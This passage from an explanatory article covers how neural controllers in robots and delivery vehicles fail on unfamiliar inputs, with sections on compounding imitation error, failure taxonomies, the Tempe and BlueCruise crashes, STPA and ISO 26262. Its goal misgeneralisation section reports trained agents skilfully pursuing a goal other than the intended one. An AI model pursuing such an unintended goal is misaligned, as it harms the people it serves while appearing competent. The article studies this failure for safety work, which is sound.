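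Some controllers also include real randomness. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) tests robot policies that start from random numbers and refine them in five steps into a short series of movements, so the same image can lead to different movements on two attempts. This *sampling noise* is the easiest of these problems to measure, since engineers can run the policy a thousand times on one image and record the spread. They can also fix the random numbers, which makes the policy repeatable but does not help them predict what it will do with a new image.

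### From the image to the brake

The delivery vehicle could use several modules instead of a single network. A perception network would turn the image into an estimate, such as a pedestrian 15 metres ahead walking left. A prediction module would calculate where that person will be in two seconds, a planner would choose where to stop, and a low-level controller would set the brake pressure. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone with the same four stages, the last of which drives the propellers.

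Later stages can compensate for a wrong estimate. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the perception network places the pedestrian at 25 metres instead of 15. The planner calculates a deceleration of v²/(2d) = 100/50 = 2 m/s², although the real distance requires 3.3 m/s². If the next image gives the correct distance, the planner brakes harder and the vehicle stops in time.

Missing the pedestrian completely is more dangerous. With brakes that achieve 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, and it travels one metre between images. The network can miss the pedestrian at 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11 metres, and the vehicle can still stop in time if the network detects the pedestrian at 10 metres. After a sixth miss, 9 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

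Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are correlated over time. Training mixes images from many trips and kinds of weather, whereas a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip. If low sun or an unusual coat causes it to miss someone in one image, it will probably cause misses in the next five as well. If the chance of a miss is 1% per image, the chance of six in a row may therefore be close to 1%, rather than the one in a trillion it would be if the misses were independent. Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive misses a system can tolerate and how it could recognise a persistent error early enough. They regard detecting such shifts during operation as a largely open problem.

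A planner can also amplify an error. If it orders an emergency stop whenever the estimated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 50%, an error that raises the estimate from 49% to 51% switches the command from no braking to full braking.

When one network turns the image directly into a command, engineers have no intermediate estimate to inspect, so they cannot easily tell whether the network overlooked a pedestrian or misjudged the distance. The vehicle's mass limits the effect of brief errors. A false command for full braking slows the vehicle by only 0.5 m/s if it lasts a tenth of a second, but stops it in the middle of traffic if it lasts two seconds.

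Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge OOD inputs by their effect on the whole system. Their drone may fail to detect both an unfamiliar breed of bird far away and a tree nearby, but the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable. A score for how unfamiliar an image is, or for how often the network errs, does not measure these effects. A system-level result for one machine, however, does not carry over to another. The same perception network may be acceptable in a slow warehouse cart and unacceptable in a van.

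A robot in operation also has to do something even when its inputs are unfamiliar. Landing is an obvious fallback for the drone, but Sinha and colleagues note that landing on a busy road would create a new hazard.

### How commands change the next input

A controller can create its own unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a steering network processes ten images per second and lets the vehicle drift 2 centimetres to the right with each one. After five seconds the vehicle is a metre off course, and the camera shows the street from a position that competent drivers rarely take. The training data barely constrain the network's steering there, so the vehicle may drift further. The NVIDIA team's shifted and rotated training images counter this kind of drift.

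Modular systems have similar feedback. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, engineers collect data on how other aircraft and people respond to a drone while it flies slowly and cautiously. If the drone then flies aggressively using a model built from these data, the aircraft and people react in ways the data do not cover, and the model becomes dangerously inaccurate.

Ordinary training assumes that a network's outputs do not affect its later inputs, but when the network is a controller, they do. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this feedback for policies that learn by copying an expert.

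Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy, and J(π*) is the expert's. If the policy deviates from the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A network with an error rate of ε = 0.0001 that issues ten commands a second takes T = 1,000 steps in 100 seconds of driving. If its errors do not compound, the expected number of mistakes in that time is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If they do compound, the worst-case bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 mistakes.

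A simple case reaches this bound. Because ε is an average over the whole run, all of the error can fall on the first step, which then goes wrong with probability 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. If the policy never recovers from that mistake, it gets all 1,000 steps wrong in 10% of runs and none wrong in the rest, an average of 100 mistakes per run. On held-out recordings of the expert, this policy scores 99.99%, the same as a policy that averages 0.1 mistakes per run.

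The bound does not predict how a particular vehicle will behave. Most roads and machines allow some recovery. The real number lies between 0.1 and 100, and the held-out score alone does not narrow that range.

### Continuous commands

In the formula T²ε, each command is either right or wrong, but steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so a small deviation can grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. If each step instead shrinks the deviation by 5% and adds a new error of 1 millimetre, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres.

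*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitating policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the expert's data, even if the expert's control is stable and smooth. The proof constructs control problems in which this happens to every policy from a class of simple, smooth policies. For discrete commands, the growth is at most polynomial. More complex policies reduce the error growth in the constructed problems, and ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the ideal path.

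Many robot policies now use *action chunking*, which means they produce several commands at once and execute them before processing a new image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks limit compounding error, however long the run lasts, if the machine is stable without feedback. A typical quadcopter drone does not meet this condition, because it tips over unless its controller constantly corrects it.

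*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies deciding at every step, but from older observations, performed about as well as policies with chunks. This casts doubt on the idea that chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. The paper also shows that error can still grow exponentially with chunking. Over H steps, the worst-case error can grow like 2^H for a policy that uses only the current state, and at least like (k + 1)^(H/k) for one with chunks of k commands. For 80 steps and chunks of eight, these factors are about 10²⁴ and 3.5 billion, so neither provides a useful safety limit. Chunks also delay the response to anything new. At ten commands a second, a chunk of eight would commit the delivery vehicle to its course for 0.8 seconds, or 8 metres.

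### Training on corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), a method that changes the training data instead. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's runs. The policy then controls the machine while the expert supplies the right command for each situation the machine reaches. Engineers add these situations and commands to the data, retrain the network and repeat. If a vehicle drifts towards the kerb, the data will soon contain views from the kerb together with the steering that leads back to the lane.

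With enough rounds of training, the bound for the best policy becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)

Here u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε_N is the lowest that a single policy can achieve on the situations from all N rounds, and the O(1) term does not grow with T. Suppose ε_N is again 0.0001. If the expert can always recover within about five steps, u is roughly 5, and the main term is 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 instead of 100. But if a single wrong command can send the vehicle off a bridge, u can be as large as 1,000 and the main term is 100 again, so collecting corrections is most useful when mistakes are reversible.

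Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track from which the kart could fall. A person supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 images. A policy trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. In a platform game, the policy that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get away from one.

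DAgger adds to the training data the situations that a controller's own errors produce in the places where engineers run it. An unfamiliar object such as a pony is included only if it appears during those runs. DAgger also needs an expert to give the right command for situations the controller created, which is harder for a human driver than driving.

### Robot policies in unfamiliar scenes

Recent experiments measure how much unfamiliar scenes affect *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red cube on the green cube", and output a robot's movements. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of attempts.

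Zheng and colleagues trained π0.5 on successful runs of a simulated robot arm and then tested it on unseen objects and cluttered tabletops. They also trained a version on additional runs in which a motion-planning program corrected the first policy's failures. Their full method adds a second network component that learns from uncorrected failures and steers the policy away from similar movements. The table shows the success rates over 150 trials for the familiar scene and 75 for each unfamiliar one.

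| Training | Stacking cubes, familiar scene | Stacking cubes, clutter | Lifting an unseen cylinder | Sorting unseen fruit, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 71.3% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| With corrected failures | 76.7% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Full method | 84.7% | 48.0% | 62.7% | 64.0% |

Cube stacking allows the most direct comparison because the task stays the same and only the clutter is new. The success rate fell by 55 points in the cluttered scene, far too much to be due to chance, although each set of 75 trials used only 25 starting arrangements. Adding corrected failures raised the success rate by 5 points in the familiar scene and 25 in the cluttered one, but most attempts in the cluttered scene still failed, even with the full method.

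Part of the improvement could come from having more data, because the corrections added 1,000 runs to the 1,500 successful ones. An experiment by Chen and colleagues on a physical robot arm suggests that more successful runs alone would not have helped much. They also used π0.5, and their three tasks were placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and inserting a plug into a socket. For the unfamiliar condition, they changed the tablecloth and background, dimmed the light, lit the table from one side, and placed the objects randomly. Each policy made 30 attempts per task in each condition.

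With 50 human demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 67.8% in familiar conditions and 52.2% in unfamiliar ones. Doubling the demonstrations raised the familiar rate to 78.9% but the unfamiliar rate only to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues then let a policy fail repeatedly in a simulated copy of the workspace and trained it to avoid the movements that had led to failure. This policy used 50 human demonstrations plus simulated ones, and succeeded 84.4% of the time in familiar conditions and 72.2% in unfamiliar ones. With 90 attempts per average, the 95% intervals extend about ten points either side, so the small gain in unfamiliar conditions from extra demonstrations could be chance. The improvement from 52.2% to 72.2% is more convincing because the intervals barely overlap.

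Performance dropped much less in these physical tests than in Zheng's simulation, even though both groups used π0.5. The tasks and the changes differed, so the results do not show that physical robots cope better. But because the drop can vary this much for the same model, an engineer cannot look up a single number for how a given model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between similar situations. Zheng and colleagues had a physical robot arm pick up a yellow cube from five starting arrangements, ten times each. Without steering away from failures, the policy succeeded in half of the 50 attempts, but its successes ranged from none out of ten in one arrangement to nine in another. With steering, it succeeded in 92% of attempts and at least eight times in every arrangement.

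Training can also target recovery after something goes wrong. In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) left π0.5 unchanged and trained small additional policies to correct its movements after a failure, such as a dropped object. Over three simulated tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate rose from 36.7% to 66.7%. On a physical robot, the success rate was 61.7%. These trials test recovery from bad states rather than responses to new objects, so they are more like the example of the kart on the edge of its track than the pony example.

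### Where the failures occur

Chen and colleagues report that, before training on failures, the robot's most common failure in unfamiliar conditions was a near miss in the final phase of a task. The arm would bring the plug to the socket but not within the tolerance of about 3 millimetres, or the broom would touch the cube but push it in the wrong direction. The changed lighting shifted the arm's aim slightly, and the final phase had the least room for error. Chen and colleagues base this on representative runs and give no count for the physical robot.

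They also measured when the policy's chance of success in a failing run drops below 50%. For 192 failed runs in simulation, they returned the simulator to earlier moments and let the policy try again 16 to 32 times from each. In about half of the runs, the drop happened in the same phase of the task. After the training on failures, it happened 31 steps later, or about three seconds at the robot's ten steps a second. The extra time would help a person or a backup system intervene, if either could recognise the failure in time.

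Hu and colleagues also saw failures recur. The robot left a cable on the ground, put vegetables in the wrong dish, or held a can over the bin without letting go. They catalogued such failures and trained a corrective policy for each recoverable category. During operation, a separate vision-language model compares recent images with the catalogue and selects the matching policy. If the failure fits no category, the system makes no correction and the original policy keeps issuing commands.

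## Why the failures are hard to sort into categories

Hu and colleagues compiled a catalogue of failures for their robot. Safety engineers have relied on such catalogues for mechanical and electrical parts for decades. They call each recognisable way a part fails a *failure mode*. In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they list the failure modes of each part of a machine and work out how each would affect the whole machine.

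### What failure categories are for

If the valve that lets gas into a boiler sticks open, nobody can turn the burner off and the boiler overheats. If it sticks closed, the burner goes out and the building gets cold. Suppose the maintenance records cover 500 valves over ten years, or 5,000 valve-years, and contain 10 valves that stuck open and 25 that stuck closed. The dangerous failure, sticking open, then has a rate of 10/5,000 = 0.002 per valve per year.

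With these categories, engineers can choose a protection and calculate what it achieves. If they test each valve once a year, a valve that sticks open goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that it is stuck open at any moment is about one in a thousand. With two valves in series, gas keeps flowing only if both stick open, and the chance of that is about one in a million if they stick independently. In a cooling system, the dangerous failure is a valve that sticks closed, so engineers would install the two valves in parallel.

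The list of valve failures is useful for four reasons. It covers nearly all cases, and two more entries can cover valves that leak or stop halfway. Its categories do not overlap, since a valve cannot be stuck open and closed at once. It still applies after a valve is replaced, because a new valve of the same type sticks in the same ways and at roughly the same rates. And in a given system, the category is enough to predict the consequence. Retraining a network is the counterpart of replacing a valve, and it produces new weights each time.

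A neural network that controls brakes has no part that can stick, and it performs the same arithmetic whether its command is right or wrong, so nobody can identify its failure modes by examining its mechanism. Researchers have had to base the categories on something else.

### Sorting by cause

Failures are hard to sort by whether the fault lies in the training data, the model or the sensor, because one failure can involve all three. Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes too late for a cyclist on a rainy evening. A drop of water had blurred the lens, and the training data contained few rainy evenings. A dry lens, more recordings of rainy evenings or a larger network that coped with the blur could each have prevented the failure, so it belongs in all three categories.

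Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, divide the causes of neural networks' limitations into nature (the architecture, including its inability to reason about cause and effect) and nurture (biased data, insufficient training or poor labels). Engineers can often fix nurture problems with better data or training, whereas nature problems are harder to resolve, so it would help to know which kind a problem is. But Pavlitska and colleagues trace some limitations to both. For example, people may be unable to explain a network's output because its developers documented it badly or because networks work statistically.

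Failures with the same cause can also have different consequences. The same gap in the data may make the vehicle miss a pony or brake hard in traffic for a drifting plastic bag.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, code each failure on four scales instead of assigning it to a single category: who suffers what kind of harm, how far people intended the failure, how hard it was to prevent, and at which stage of the product's life it arose. They concede that ratings of intention and preventability depend on who makes them. Unfamiliar inputs make this problem worse. The intention scale calls a failure "accidental" if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and "negligent" if somebody could have. The designers of the delivery vehicle know that strange objects will turn up on the street, but not which ones, so a failure to brake for a pony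 fits either label.

### Sorting by a property of the network

Pavlitska and colleagues note that there is no common taxonomy of the limitations of neural networks. They use one by Sämann and others, which lists five:

- lack of generalisation: the network performs poorly on data that differ from its training data;
- lack of efficiency: it needs so much computing power that its results may come late;
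- lack of explainability: people cannot follow how it arrives at an output;
- lack of plausibility: it confidently reports impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air;
- lack of robustness: small changes to the input, including deliberate attacks, degrade its output.

These categories overlap. Pavlitska and colleagues mention adversarial conditions under both generalisation and robustness. In their examples of attacks, a previously unseen object in front of the car is a generalisation problem, a specially crafted object is a robustness problem, and an object with an unrealistic shape is a plausibility problem. An attacker who places a strangely shaped inflatable figure on the road could exploit all three at once.

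A network that nobody can explain may still brake correctly for years, so lack of explainability is not itself a way of failing. Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as an obstacle to checking safety rather than a direct hazard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, divides the problems differently. It lists six properties for car cameras and separates "domain shift" from "generalization". The first snowy street of the winter would therefore fall under one heading in Sämann's list and arguably under two in the ISO list.

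The five names still apply after retraining, but only because they are general enough to apply to almost any network. Engineers cannot use them to predict which streets will cause trouble after the next round of training, or what the consequences will be. Pavlitska and colleagues had to choose a specific hazard for each limitation before they could rate its risk. For lack of generalisation, they chose a collision with an object that the network fails to detect, but the same limitation could equally make a car brake when nothing is in its way.

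### Sorting by disagreement with people

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) compares a network's label for an image with a person's. It starts from an image that both label the same way and alters it slightly. The network and the person can then each keep the old label, switch to another or be undecided, which makes nine combinations. One is an *invariant example*, in which the person now sees a different object but the network keeps the old label. Three others are *adversarial examples*, in which the network is confident but the person disagrees or cannot decide. Two are *uncertainty examples*, in which the person is sure but the network is undecided. The remaining three count as "no error".

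The nine combinations cover every logical possibility and do not overlap, but their names are less reliable. In one of the "no error" combinations, the network and the person both switch to a new label. Their new labels must agree if there are only two labels, but can differ if there are three. For example, after an image of a bicycle is altered, the network might report a vehicle while the person sees a pedestrian. Xu, Ruan and Huang also define a *reachability example*, in which the probability of a label rises by more than people would expect. Many adversarial examples meet that definition too.

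The scheme has a more basic limitation for unfamiliar inputs: it applies only to images within a small distance of one that the network already labels correctly, and an image of a pony on a wet street may not be close to any such image. It also doesn't account for where the object is, so mistaking a pedestrian for a post counts as the same type of error whether she is on the far pavement or directly in front of the car.

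### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
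| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
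| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the type changed. It therefore lost the record of the woman's movement across the road each time it reclassified her. It predicted that she would travel along a lane when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and that she would stay where she was when it classified her as an unknown object. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only if it continuously classified her as a pedestrian and measured her speed.

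When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 44.6 mph (72 km/h). It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, even though the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased the force gradually. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

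A classification by cause can rule out a broken sensor. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) both detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failure. A gap in the training data is a plausible cause, because a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, but the sequence of labels does not prove it. The rules about discarded positions and crosswalks and the suppression of braking were design decisions. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor oversight of operators, contributed to the crash.

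The crash fits at least three of Sämann's five limitations. The software dealt badly with an unusual combination of person and bicycle (generalisation). It kept changing its label for the woman although she had not changed (robustness). Its labels also went from vehicle to bicycle within seconds, a change no real object makes (plausibility).

The comparison with human judgement gives no single answer either, even if one ignores its restriction to slightly altered images. If an attentive person would have seen a pedestrian throughout, the software's error switched back and forth between two categories in less than five seconds. It resembled an uncertainty example when the software reported an unknown object, and an adversarial example when the software reported a vehicle or a bicycle, although nobody had attacked it.

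Scott and Yampolskiy code the same crash as a physical harm to an individual that was negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in the testing stage. In their account, the car's software treated the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many actual false alarms had made the ride jerky. In the NTSB's record, however, the software tracked her until impact, and the worry about false alarms explains only why braking was suppressed for one second. Someone working from that record could reasonably have chosen the design stage instead.

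After the crash, Uber changed how the software combined its sensor data, made it keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and stopped it from suppressing braking. Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which it said recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the new software could have avoided the crash, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not isolate one cause.

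### A crash without a defect

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph zone. The impact pushed that car into another stopped ahead of it, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

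Two seconds before impact, the Ford's combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and almost 5 metres to the right. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the data showed no vehicle. A stationary vehicle appeared 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5, so it did not activate. A separate driver-monitoring camera system rated the driver as attentive, with high confidence, for the last five seconds. The NTSB found that she was impaired by alcohol or drugs and had probably been using her phone.

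The organisations involved explained these crashes differently. Skores (2026) reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the NTSB named the drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor, while Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began its own investigation and concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor.

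These statements can all be true, because they depend on what one expects of the system. Scott and Yampolskiy use the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's definition of failure, which is that a component does not perform its *expected* function under *specified* conditions. The NTSB judged that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems at the time. By Leveson's definition, a system that was never expected to stop from 72 mph for a parked car did not fail when it didn't stop. An FMEA of that system would then have no entry for either crash.

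### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

The cars in Tempe and Philadelphia did too little, but a machine can also act skilfully and achieve the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this in programs that learn by trial and error from a reward. One program learned to play a video game in which it had to run past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so running to the coin and running to the right end took the same movements and earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

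Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a program keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. They distinguish it from a loss of competence, in which the program would fall into a pit or get stuck. The program misses the coin in both cases, so both failures get the same score on a test that counts only coins.

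Failures that fall into the same category can have very different consequences. Suppose a delivery robot learned its job in a district where every customer lived behind the door nearest the street. In a new district, a robot that has lost its competence might stop at the kerb with the parcel. A robot that has learned to go to the nearest door would open the gate, climb the steps and leave a patient's medicine with a stranger. The company would record both as failed deliveries. An alarm that reacts to hesitant or jerky movements could detect the first failure but not the second. Better motor skills would make the robot less likely to stop at the kerb, but they would also make a robot that heads for the nearest door more likely to reach it, even when it is the wrong one.

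Engineers can test for the difference by changing one feature of the scene at a time. If the robot still goes smoothly to the nearest door after they move the customer, it has probably learned the wrong goal. The distinction is not clear-cut, because observers infer the goal from the behaviour, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. The game-playing program may have learned to reach the end of the level, to reach a wall or to move right, and these goals would lead to different behaviour in a level with a new layout.

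The same ambiguity arises on public roads. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride's self-driving cars after 16 crashes. In some of them, the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency said the cars' performance might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". A car that cuts into a gap may have misjudged the gap, or it may have judged it correctly and given too little weight to the driver behind. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older software could change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance, a description that fits either explanation.

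### A taxonomy that holds for two robot policies

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, offer evidence that failures can follow a stable pattern. They trained two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on the same 40 simulated tasks, then tested them on 90 other tasks with 74 distinct instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60. One person then assigned each failing instruction to one of four failure modes.

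| Failure mode | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

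In the first two modes, which make up more than 70% of the failing instructions, the robot targets the wrong object, sometimes with perfect skill. A success rate would not distinguish these cases from a missed grasp.

The four modes predict which failures a person can correct with one sentence. After watching a failure, the person writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", and a language model translates this into a small addition to the robot's movements during that interval, without changing the policy's weights. Kwon and colleagues expected this to help only with execution misalignment, because an added movement can deepen a grasp but does not indicate which bowl the robot should take.

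They tested this on a physical arm running π0.5 after moving the robot's base. The correction raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 attempts to 30 in 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes, which failed for lack of a plan, stayed at 0 in 30 either way. This is better evidence than most taxonomies have, because the results could have contradicted the classification.

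The similar percentages for the two models are less convincing evidence of stability. With 60 to 73 instructions per model, a share of 50% has a 95% interval of plus or minus 11 to 13 percentage points, which is too wide to detect moderate differences. Both models also learned from the same 40 tasks, which may explain the pattern better than their architectures do. Kwon and colleagues did not retrain the models on other data or with other random seeds, although D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies can disagree about individual inputs.

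The share of failures in each category also depends on what is unfamiliar. In simulation, where the instructions were new, execution misalignment accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions. On the physical arm, where the position of the base was new, every failure in picking up an object was a missed grasp. An engineer therefore cannot apply the percentages from one kind of shift to another.

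Task misunderstanding and perception failure overlap in one case, where the same physical error can count as either. If the robot takes the wrong bowl, the failure counts as task misunderstanding when the instruction was to take "the middle bowl" and as perception failure when the instruction named the object directly.

Within the correctable mode, too, the same correction can help one run and harm another. On a task with a mug and a microwave, Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction in all 50 runs. It made 5 of the 9 failed runs succeed, but it made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail.

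The most important problem for safety is that Kwon and colleagues sort failures by whether a sentence can fix them, which has little to do with how much harm the failures cause. A grasp 3 centimetres too high is harmless with an empty bowl but dangerous with a pan of hot oil.

### Sorting commands by their effect

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) avoids the question of what went wrong inside the network. Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method suits AI. Traditional hazard analysis works best when engineers can trace accidents to broken parts, but an AI system can cause a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

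An STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. Next, they draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. Then they work out when each command would be unsafe, and finally they look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to apply to the delivery vehicle's brakes.

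| Type of unsafe command | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian ahead |
| Given when unsafe | It brakes fully in fast traffic with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking 5 metres before the pedestrian instead of 15 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still crossing |

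Almost any dangerous command fits somewhere in this list. Braking at half the necessary force fits less neatly, but analysts usually treat it as a command that is unsafe because of its size. Engineers can write the list before anyone trains the network, and it stays valid after retraining, because it contains nothing about weights, data or architecture. Each unsafe command also comes with a predicted consequence, because analysts call a command unsafe only after linking it to a hazard.

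The Tempe collision is much easier to describe as a car failing to brake for a person in its path. The same description fits the Philadelphia crash, even though the software recorded quite different things. An engineer who wants a second system to brake when the first does not can start from this description without determining what caused either crash.

The types still overlap a little. The software in Tempe began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact, so one analyst could classify the braking command as too late and another as not given. The overlap seldom matters, because the hazard is the same and the remedy is earlier braking in both cases.

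A larger problem appears in the fourth step, when analysts look for the causes of an unsafe command. Barrett and colleagues examine the controller's algorithm, its model of the process it controls, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays. This again sorts failures by cause, and the Tempe crash would fall into several of the categories. The overlap is less harmful in STPA because analysts can record several causes for one unsafe command, but the method does not identify which unfamiliar scenes will trigger the network's errors.

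Analysts also have to list the situations in which a command would be unsafe. "A pedestrian ahead" is easy to think of. To cover a truck carrying traffic lights, they would have to imagine it in advance or write a general condition such as "an object that does not require braking". The vehicle can apply that general condition only if some component recognises which objects meet it.

The engineers can therefore establish that the delivery vehicle could kill someone if it gets no braking command in front of a pedestrian, whatever the network computed. They got a rate of 0.002 per year from the valve's records, but they can't get a rate for the missing command from STPA.

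## How safety standards assign a risk class, and what they need to know

Engineers can assign a risk class to the braking network without knowing how often it fails. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road vehicle electronics, they rate the situations in which a failure would cause harm. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, they rate how much control the software has. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, ties its classes to numerical failure rates, but engineers normally calculate those rates for hardware, not software.

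### Severity, exposure and controllability

The procedure in ISO 26262 is a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA). According to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), engineers begin by combining operational situations, such as driving past a school, with operating modes and system malfunctions. They describe the resulting hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, because they can judge the consequences only at that level. For example, they would write "the vehicle does not brake" rather than "the network outputs 0.04". A malfunction in a particular situation is called a *hazardous event*.

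Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (probably or certainly fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4. Most drivers meet an E1 situation less than once a year and an E4 situation on almost every trip. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where the people involved can hardly avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, where D carries the strictest requirements. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a rule for finding the level by adding the three ratings. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. If the sum is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the event receives no ASIL and falls under "quality management" (QM), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

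Suppose the delivery vehicle fails to brake at 36 km/h with a person in its path. The collision can kill, so severity is S3. The vehicle carries no driver, and the person has little time to jump aside, so controllability is C3. Only exposure then varies between situations.

| Situation in which the vehicle does not brake | Exposure | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider on a horse ahead, less than once a year | E1 | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | A |
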